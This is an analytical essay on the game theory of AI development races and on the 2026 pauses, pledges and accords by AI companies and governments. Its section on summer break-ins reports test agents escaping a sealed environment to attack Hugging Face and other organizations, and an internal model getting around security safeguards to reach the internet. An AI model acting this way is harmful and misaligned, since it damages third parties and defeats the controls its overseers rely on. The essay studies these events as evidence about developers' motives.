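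Below 20 percent, both build and neither regrets it, so they have nothing to coordinate, though members of the public who expect to gain less may still object. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts in a similar situation. Two players who always choose unsafe development can expect 68 points in total if nothing goes wrong, compared with 59 if they always play safe. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Once that risk exceeds about 13 percent, both would do better by always playing safe, yet unsafe play remains tempting in every round.

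When the risk is between 20 and 50 percent, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built. At a risk of 30 percent, each gets a payoff of 0.875 instead of 1. A developer who breaks a promise to abstain while his rival keeps it gains 0.4. For the promise to hold, someone has to impose a penalty larger than that gain and catch the cheating early enough for the penalty to matter.

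Above 50 percent, the developers are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Neither wants to build if the other abstains, so an agreement to abstain gives nobody a reason to cheat. But each still wants to build if he thinks the other will. How confident he has to be in his rival depends on the risk. He should abstain if the chance that the rival abstains is greater than:

0.75 × (1 − p)/(1.25p − 0.25)

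At a 60 percent risk of disaster, he needs to be 60 percent sure of his rival. At 80 percent, he needs to be only 20 percent sure, and at 90 percent about 9 percent sure.

A stronger shared belief in the danger therefore changes what an agreement has to do. If developers put the risk at 30 percent, the agreement must overcome their temptation to cheat. At 60 percent they already want to comply and only need reassurance that their rivals will too. They still need some way to check on each other, because a developer who puts the risk at 60 percent will build if he suspects that his rival puts it at 30. Without inspections or other evidence, two developers who both put the risk at 60 percent could both build.

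Much of this depends on the assumption that a second builder adds no risk. That would be roughly true if every such system had the same hidden flaw. If each project had an independent chance p of disaster, the chance of surviving two projects would be (1 − p)². A developer whose rival was building would then do better to abstain when p was above 60 percent, and restraint would not require trust.

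### *Racing to the Precipice*

Developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models that choice as a race between several teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Only the winner's safety level, s, affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

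A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

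s = μ/(en)

With two teams, and with μ and enmity both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe, but it can expect to get only half as much.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

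| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of the teams' skill increases the risk because teams can then tell when being less safe would help them. A team that learns it is weak has little hope of winning safely, so it takes chances. When everyone's skill is public, the best team always wins, but it can be careful only if it has a comfortable lead. If the second team is close behind, the leader has to cut its own safety until the follower no longer thinks competing is worthwhile.

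More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five. Armstrong and colleagues thought merging teams would help in most other cases, and they also recommended building trust to reduce enmity.

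Every team in this model knows it is completely exposed to the disaster, yet the teams still cut corners on safety. This counts heavily against the idea that exposure is enough to make people careful. But Armstrong and colleagues left out most of the ways people escape such situations. Their teams choose once, cannot decline to race and cannot respond when a rival becomes less careful.

### Whether a selfish person should want to win

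In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned whether AI developers are in an arms race at all. She compared three games, including an arms race and a "suicide race". In the arms race, weapons cost one unit and a player who builds them alone takes all ten of the other player's units, so building is always better. In the suicide race, everyone loses ten units if anyone builds, so nobody has a reason to build, even if the other player does.

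Her third game lies between these two. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone loses ten units, and otherwise the players go back to taking each other's things. A player who builds alone loses one unit on average, because the possible gain from conquest offsets the possible loss from disaster, leaving only the unit spent on building. The other player loses ten on average. If both build, each loses an average of six. As in the assurance game, each player does best to copy the other.

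By the same arithmetic, a selfish player in Grace's game should always build when the risk is below 45 percent and never when it is above 90 percent. The two-developer game has no range of risk in which a developer should never build, because building costs nothing there and always improves his position if his rival builds too. Grace said she had made up her numbers and the real thresholds could be anywhere. She concluded only that it is far from obvious that going faster is in anyone's interest.

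Grace also built a spreadsheet in which two players divide their effort between speed and safety, and some of the safety work helps the rival too. In one of her examples, an unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival spends everything on speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. In the model, the other player should still put everything into safety, though most people would probably say he should race. Choosing safety leaves him no chance of coming first, but half of his safety work carries over to the rival, and he is better off losing to a fairly safe rival than winning with an unsafe AI.

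The example depends on the rival using the research. Grace reported this objection from friends, along with the worry that a foreign government might have worse values or make foolish decisions that nobody could later undo. She found it hard to see why competent foreigners with a safe superintelligence would do so much worse than her own side, but admitted that the question was complicated.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. AI companies are clearly racing, but cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates would be racing too, and each should still ask whether its horse was full of treasure or enemy soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the race to justify endangering others and to argue that rivals will never agree to stop, and both arguments require that racing benefits those who do it.

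*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case about governments, responding to the usual argument for racing, which treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that speed leaves less time for caution, that the prize may be smaller than people think, and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. If the last point is right, a government that speeds up because it expects a race helps cause one.

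*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes close to the opposite conclusion. In this 2025 paper's model, nearly all the benefits go to the winner, and the "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which rational players launch a technology even though its risks to them outweigh its benefits. Making the shared catastrophe worse enlarges this region. The two-developer game helps explain how this could happen. If a rival is certain to build, a developer faces the same disaster whether or not he builds too, so the disaster doesn't affect his decision, however bad it is. A greater danger then makes the race worse for both developers without giving either a reason to leave it.

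Grace and *Strategic Preemption* disagree mostly about what a player should expect from his rival. A greater danger may not deter anyone if the rival will build regardless, but it makes stopping more attractive to both players if the rival would stop on seeing others stop. Grace's advice is more useful in the second case, because talking to the rival can then change what he does.

### When a rival's victory seems as bad as death

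Some people think that if a rival won the race, they would lose everything that makes survival worthwhile. In the two-developer game, this lowers a developer's payoff from a rival's success from 0.5 to 0. At an 80 percent risk of disaster, he then needs to be about 29 percent sure that the rival will abstain, instead of 20 percent, before he abstains himself. The change matters more if each project carries its own risk. He then no longer has any reason to abstain once his rival is building, because he expects nothing from a world in which the rival wins.

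The belief that losing the race would be as bad as the disaster may be more reasonable for leaders than for their citizens. If a foreign power became overwhelmingly strong, most people in the defeated country would probably go on living, with less freedom or less money. Their president might lose his office, his fortune and perhaps his life. He could therefore truthfully say that the two outcomes would be equally bad for him, and race on behalf of millions of people for whom losing would be much better than the disaster.

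*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which had not yet been peer reviewed, models whether states could rationally hold back. Two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause and make it as safe as possible. In this model, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues, catastrophe can be much worse than losing to the rival, so a state can prefer a safe defeat to a risky victory.

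They found four possible situations:

- If both states think the catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
- If both fear defeat more, they race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races, because the weaker state sees a chance to overtake a careful leader.

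A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence can also help, because neither state can then be sure that a sprint would succeed.

The 15 percent risk falls in the range where both developers in the earlier game would choose to build. The results differ because those developers can lose only their present lives, worth 1, and a sole builder could gain just as much from success. Roussel and colleagues allow the loss to be many times larger than the gain, as it might be for a government that cares about its country's future. A selfish leader with a few years to live might not value the loss so highly. Their model therefore supports the hope of a pause only if leaders give a good deal of weight to their countries' survival.

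### The most optimistic developer

The developers may also disagree about p. Suppose one thinks the risk is 40 percent and the other thinks it is 70 percent. The optimist will build whatever the other does. If the pessimist knows this, he will build too, because he expects 0.375 from building and only 0.15 from standing aside. The optimist's lower estimate therefore leads both to build, even though the pessimist would much prefer that neither did, which would be worth 1 to him.

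With more developers, it becomes likely that at least one will go ahead by mistake, even if none of them is biased. Suppose the true risk is 60 percent and any developer who puts it below 50 percent will go ahead. Their estimates are right on average but typically miss by about ten percentage points (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten). One developer then has a 16 percent chance of going ahead by mistake. With five developers, the chance that at least one does is 58 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent.

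Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and the person who judges it most favourably acts. One of their examples is a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery, which any one of them could do alone.

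They recommended that people in this position share their evidence and give weight to what the others have decided. If nine well-informed developers have looked at a project and refused to start it, the tenth should suspect that his own estimate of the danger is too low. But he may have good reasons to ignore this advice. The nine may have copied each other, or they may be urging caution to gain time for their own projects. Deferring to the group also doesn't help if everyone has made the same mistake. The founders of AI companies may be unusually optimistic, because people who think a project will probably kill them are less likely to start it.

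### Watching each other

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. It is unclear from these answers which game they think they are playing, because people in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint pause but would be tempted to break it.

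Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, open with this exchange and ask what would make such a pause possible. In their model, two firms keep advancing until they stop for good, and the danger comes from pushing the leading technology further. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, competing firms go further than a monopolist would, but they eventually stop. Once the danger is great enough that each firm would stop if the other did, either can safely stop first because it knows the other will follow.

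If firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival, unaware that it has stopped, keeps racing, so the danger remains. When the delay is long enough, both firms may race until the disaster happens because each expects the other to continue. They could also both stop in time, so the delay makes disaster possible but not certain.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm might face a fanatic who will never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other, every stable outcome is a race to disaster. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can also do harm, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see. In one of their examples, with time measured in years, continuing the race brings disaster after one year on average. Each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational.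 If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, rational firms can agree to stop together. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, the temptation to wait breaks that agreement. If it takes less than about 7 months, a firm can risk stopping first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in September, examines slowing down instead of stopping. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading AI is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does.

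Suppose a year of work at full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50 percent, a rival's progress lowers them at half that rate, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. Suppose also that the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The formulas then give two cutoffs. If the risk is below about 12 percent a year, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between 12 and about 22 percent, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 22 percent, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not.

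In the middle range, hidden work can destroy the cooperation, because a firm that develops a much better model before releasing it can build up a lead before its rival responds. Pacing then holds only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a delay of any length, because the danger is great enough that even a firm that cheats undetected has too little to gain.

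These results can be reconciled with the warning by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models differ. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. An agreement to slow down therefore mainly needs inspectors who can confirm that each side is keeping to it. If the inspectors also reveal that the two sides are almost level, they may make a race more tempting.

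### Actors large enough to pay alone

Some protection doesn't require an agreement. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group is more likely to get something that benefits all its members if one member is large enough to gain even if it pays the whole cost. The others then benefit for free, which Olson described as the small exploiting the great.

Suppose a $10 billion safety programme would lower the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The programme would be worth $50 billion to the world. A country that would bear 30 percent of the loss would gain $15 billion, so it should pay for the whole programme even if no one else contributes. A country that would bear 10 percent should not, because its $5 billion gain is less than the cost. The United States was in the first country's position over the ozone layer, since it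 expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them.

Olson also expected the large member to stop too soon. A second programme that cost as much and lowered the risk by half a percentage point would be worth 25 billion dollars to the world but only 7.5 billion to the large country, so nobody would pay for it alone.

Few individuals are rich enough to fund large-scale prevention for their own safety, but a head of government spends public money. A president might never pay 10 billion dollars of his own to make his death slightly less likely, even if he had it. He can approve a programme of that size at almost no personal cost, and it protects him along with everyone else. His self-interest may therefore lead to more public prevention than a billionaire's, at least where a state can buy the remedy, such as safety research or better ways to detect secret projects.

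A country cannot secure restraint in the same way. If it stops building while an equally advanced rival continues, the danger may hardly change. Olson's reasoning applies better to a developer with a clear lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the most advanced system creates the danger, so the leader can remove the risk for a while by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the risk is high enough, slowing down can benefit the leader even if the rival never does. But the rival catches up while the leader slows, and then the leader can no longer keep everyone safe alone.

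## What AI leaders and governments believe and have done

In 2026, the two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each paused part of their work, citing safety. Their leaders have said for years that AI could be disastrous for everyone, which includes them. Both facts could support the hope that some people draw from shared exposure, though the same leaders went on building AI, and a company can have many reasons to pause besides its leaders' wish to stay alive.

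### What the heads of AI companies have said

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability of extinction and did not commit its signatories to any action.

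In a 2015 blog post, Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI that year, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. That phrase could cover a dictatorship or an economic collapse as well as extinction. If the bad outcome meant certain death, a selfish person should go ahead at those odds only if success would make his life at least a third better (1/0.75 = 1.33).

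Elon Musk, who runs xAI, came closest to saying that he accepts the gamble. When he introduced a new model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it was not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". The hopeful argument assumes that people who want to live will try to avoid the danger, but Musk seems to want to live partly to see what happens.

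Amodei has a more personal reason to want the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years earlier. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. To someone with this history, AI offers protection against death as well as a risk of it, and Jones's model showed how large a risk a longer life can justify.

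Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argued that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds in a dice roll, and that the right choices can make the risk "very small". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't.

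Zvi's objection is important because it is so convenient for a developer to believe that AI is very dangerous in general but fairly safe in his own hands. If he believes this, fear for his life gives him a reason to stay ahead of his rivals, since he expects their systems to be the ones that kill him.

Some critics doubt that the warnings are sincere and suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, replied in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that he could think of no other industry that had tried to attract investors by saying its product might kill everyone. He added that the heads of these companies had expressed the same worries before they held their present jobs. Altman, for example, published his post before OpenAI existed. But Bourgon also noted that the companies'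 lobbyists seemed to be working hard to avoid regulation, which is difficult to reconcile with great fear.

### Why people in danger may not feel it

Few researchers have asked officials what they think about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on the subject, a survey of 690 local officials that focused on uses such as self-driving vehicles and automated surgery.

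The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security specialists between late April and mid-July 2026, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. The respondents included former senior officials and retired generals and admirals. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the institute's report, found that 40 percent of them saw at least a 5 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2050 that would kill 10 million people or more. A third expected humans to lose control of AI within ten years, with no way to regain it. And 61 percent thought the risk of catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI.

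The specialists were clearly worried about their country, but their answers do not show that they feared for themselves. Ten million people are about one in 800 of the world's population. If the deaths fell evenly, a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe would give each person roughly a 1 in 16,000 chance of dying in it. An American's chance of dying on the roads in a single year is higher. The survey set only minimum figures, so some respondents may have had a much larger disaster in mind.

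They also worried most about misuse by an adversary, which 72 percent ranked among their top three concerns. An official who fears this may want his own country to build faster. The respondents may not be typical officials, because people who agree to answer 70 questions about AI are probably unusually interested in it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey.

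The survey's designers had in mind a decision from 1942. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton had to judge how likely the first atomic bomb was to ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and then decide whether to go ahead. If it had ignited, he and his colleagues would have died with everyone else. Readers discussing the case under *Elites and AI* pointed out that the physicists' calculations before the first test were enough to convince them it was safe. Compton's colleagues could work from known physics, but nobody has seen a superintelligence or has an equivalent theory of how one would behave. An official who wants to know how much danger he is in therefore has to choose which experts to trust.

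Experts disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that in the largest survey of AI researchers, about 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. Its own, smaller survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the danger may make people worry, or people who already worry may be the ones who study it. Because experts disagree, a leader who would prefer not to worry can easily find a distinguished scientist who shares that view.

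Many legislators have never considered the question. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. In California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, he said that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers". By his own count in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026.

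Some officials who hear about the risk of human extinction from AI are alarmed. Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* describes a dinner at which guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI. An elected official, whom Soares does not name, replied that he was much more worried about self-improving AI, which he said someone could create within three years and might wipe out humanity.

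Even people who believe in the danger may not act on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all respondents ranked AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. Some may have given the pollster a gloomy answer without much thought. Others may have felt powerless to prevent it, and Beck had warned that people who see no escape from a danger stop wanting to think about it.

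The people who build AI have heard the arguments, but their income depends on continuing. Quartz reports that Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He said they continue because of "a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race" with less responsible developers, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. If Marks is right, many developers keep building AI even though they believe they are exposed to the danger themselves.

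Those who worry most may also leave the industry or never join it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so resigning probably cost him a lot of money. That makes his resignation better evidence of real fear than an essay by a chief executive. But when people like him leave, those who worry less make the decisions, much as the most optimistic developer does under the unilateralist's curse.

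### The view that the danger is overstated

Leaders who show little concern may be right. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticized the same large survey of AI researchers, in which half of those who answered put the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5 percent or more. Dietterich was one of about 20,000 people invited, but he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who already expect doom.

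If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the results exaggerate how worried researchers are. But the researchers who answered also gave substantial probabilities to extremely good outcomes, so they were not simply pessimists. More fundamentally, nobody can check whether AI researchers are good at forecasting an event that has never happened, and knowing how to train a model does not make them experts on how a society would respond to it.

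Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the national security survey, said in September that current AI systems forget old tasks when they learn new ones, and still lack reliability and adaptability in complex environments. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, doubted that AI's present course would lead to extinction, but said this might be a failure of imagination on his part and favoured precautions anyway.

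If the true risk of catastrophe is a small fraction of 1 percent, presidents and investors have hardly anything to fear, so we can learn little from their calm about how people behave when they are in danger themselves. Even at 1 percent, a selfish person with much to gain could reasonably stay calm, though the public would have good reason to demand precautions.

### What each motive would predict

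It is hard to tell from an executive's public statements what frightened him, or whether anything did. His actions are a better guide, because different motives should lead to somewhat different behaviour.

| Motive | What it would lead the head of an AI company to do |
|---|---|
| Fear for his own life | Hold back dangerous work inside the company even if no outsider would find out; want rivals everywhere to stop too; resume only when the danger has fallen |
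| Legal liability | Stop work that has harmed outsiders; restrict what customers can use; keep records of precautions |
| Reputation and public pressure | Announce visible measures soon after bad news |
| Commercial advantage | Slow down when it is cheap; support rules that burden rivals more |

### Break-ins and pauses in the summer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The test environment should have been sealed, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

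OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training, along with evaluation, of its most capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

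A head of OpenAI would have wanted these pauses whether he feared for his life or feared lawsuits, since his company's agents had just attacked another business. Legal worries could also explain the September pause, even though the model that reached the internet apparently did little harm there, because the Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI's promise to wait for better safeguards, and not just for a set number of weeks, fits fear of losing control somewhat better than concern for appearances, but a careful lawyer would also advise it.

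In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says the pauses had a "real competitive cost". This makes it less likely that they were purely for publicity, though a second break-in could have hurt the company more.

### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

On 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing the whole industry. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was necessary because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter whose title it echoed.

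His plan had three steps:

- Each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices from inside. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult.
- The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

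This is roughly what a frightened developer in a race should want, since it would also slow his rivals and let inspectors check on them. But a developer who cared only about money could want it too. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people read the essay, although he chose to take Amodei's worries at face value.

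The other companies' replies followed their business interests only loosely. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the call for a slowdown.

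Huang would die in an AI catastrophe as surely as Amodei would. But his company sells chips to AI developers and would lose orders if they trained fewer models. Similarly, ministers in the ozone negotiations sided with their countries' chemical companies even though they were equally exposed. Commercial interest does not explain everything, though. Musk and Hassabis supported pacing even though it might have preserved the large lead that Alberto thought OpenAI and Anthropic had over their competitors. Huang may also sincerely think that the danger is small.

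The promise about evaluators looked less generous by December, when Zvi wrote that the companies were doing good things by letting evaluators in but were not giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. An executive who was mainly afraid of dying would presumably worry less about trade secrets than one who expected to survive and compete for years.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

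Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better security and a model that more reliably follows human intentions. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

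UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

This delay is the best evidence of real concern from any of the companies. Liability is a weaker explanation for it than for the summer pauses, because Anthropic was not responding to a particular accident. The delay also affected internal work that customers could not see. But Amodei announced it in a long public essay, so it could improve Anthropic's reputation, and the company had just acquired many new shareholders.

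The stock market is little help in judging the cost. UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have welcomed lower spending on racing, as Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argued they should, since each new generation of models costs far more than the last. But a broker recommended the shares and an important index added them on the same day, and either could have raised the price.

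In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The six-week delay is between 6 and 12 percent of that. He would presumably accept a much longer delay if everyone else did the same, as his other proposals suggest. He wanted the law to make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, but for the time being Anthropic would try a wait of only 14 days. A coordination problem would produce this difference whether the people involved feared death, bankruptcy or both.

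Critics attributed the proposed laws to self-interest. In 2025, David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors, a practice economists call regulatory capture. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubted this because capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the argument over AI was public.

Parts of Amodei's plan would be costly for Anthropic. He wanted companies to remain legally responsible for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the new rules, and he wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws. A company seeking only to protect itself would ask for the opposite. But a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress had leaked in October, and after criticism an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise its provisions on state laws. Public pressure may therefore explain at least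 Amodei's position on state laws.

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, beginning with evidence that people could monitor what the model was doing. They proposed measuring a model's intelligence partly by how well it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which would make comparisons between them difficult.

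Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it. Almost anyone who wants to live would say this, even someone about to take a large risk. OpenAI has to choose how large a chance of losing control it will accept, not whether to accept a certain loss, and its promise does not settle how large that chance can be.

### Washington and Beijing

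Donald Trump refused to slow AI development. In Alberto's account, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Altman answered indirectly by suggesting that a deal could earn Trump the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman was appealing to Trump's ambition rather than his wish to survive. Trump seems to have been thinking mainly about the prize and China. It is unclear from his words whether he had considered a loss of control and dismissed it, or had never taken it seriously.

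On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

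People who expected to die if a rival cheated would want penalties for cheating. The agreement signed at the White House a few weeks after alarming news had none, so concern for reputation and public pressure explain it much better than fear of death does. A frightened executive might still have signed it, since it was the only agreement on offer and outside auditors are better than none. It also suited companies that hoped to avoid stricter laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed pausing AI development and banning superintelligence, and Common Dreams reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of American voters agreed with them. Few voters rank AI among their main concerns, however, so this support may not decide many elections.

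After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Reuters and Axios reported that officials were due to meet again by November. Both leaders could want such a channel without believing that AI might cause human extinction. If an AI system attacked Chinese computers from an American data centre, each government would want to establish quickly that nobody had ordered it. The shared danger here is closer to that of an accidental war, which nearly happened in 1962 and 1983, than to that of a superintelligence.

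China's response to Amodei's proposal was hostile. Alberto writes that Xi called it a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. China had some reason to be suspicious. Amodei wanted to cooperate with China on safety, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and he argued against stopping partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Even a Chinese leader who was terrified of superintelligence could have seen the plan as a way to make him lose.

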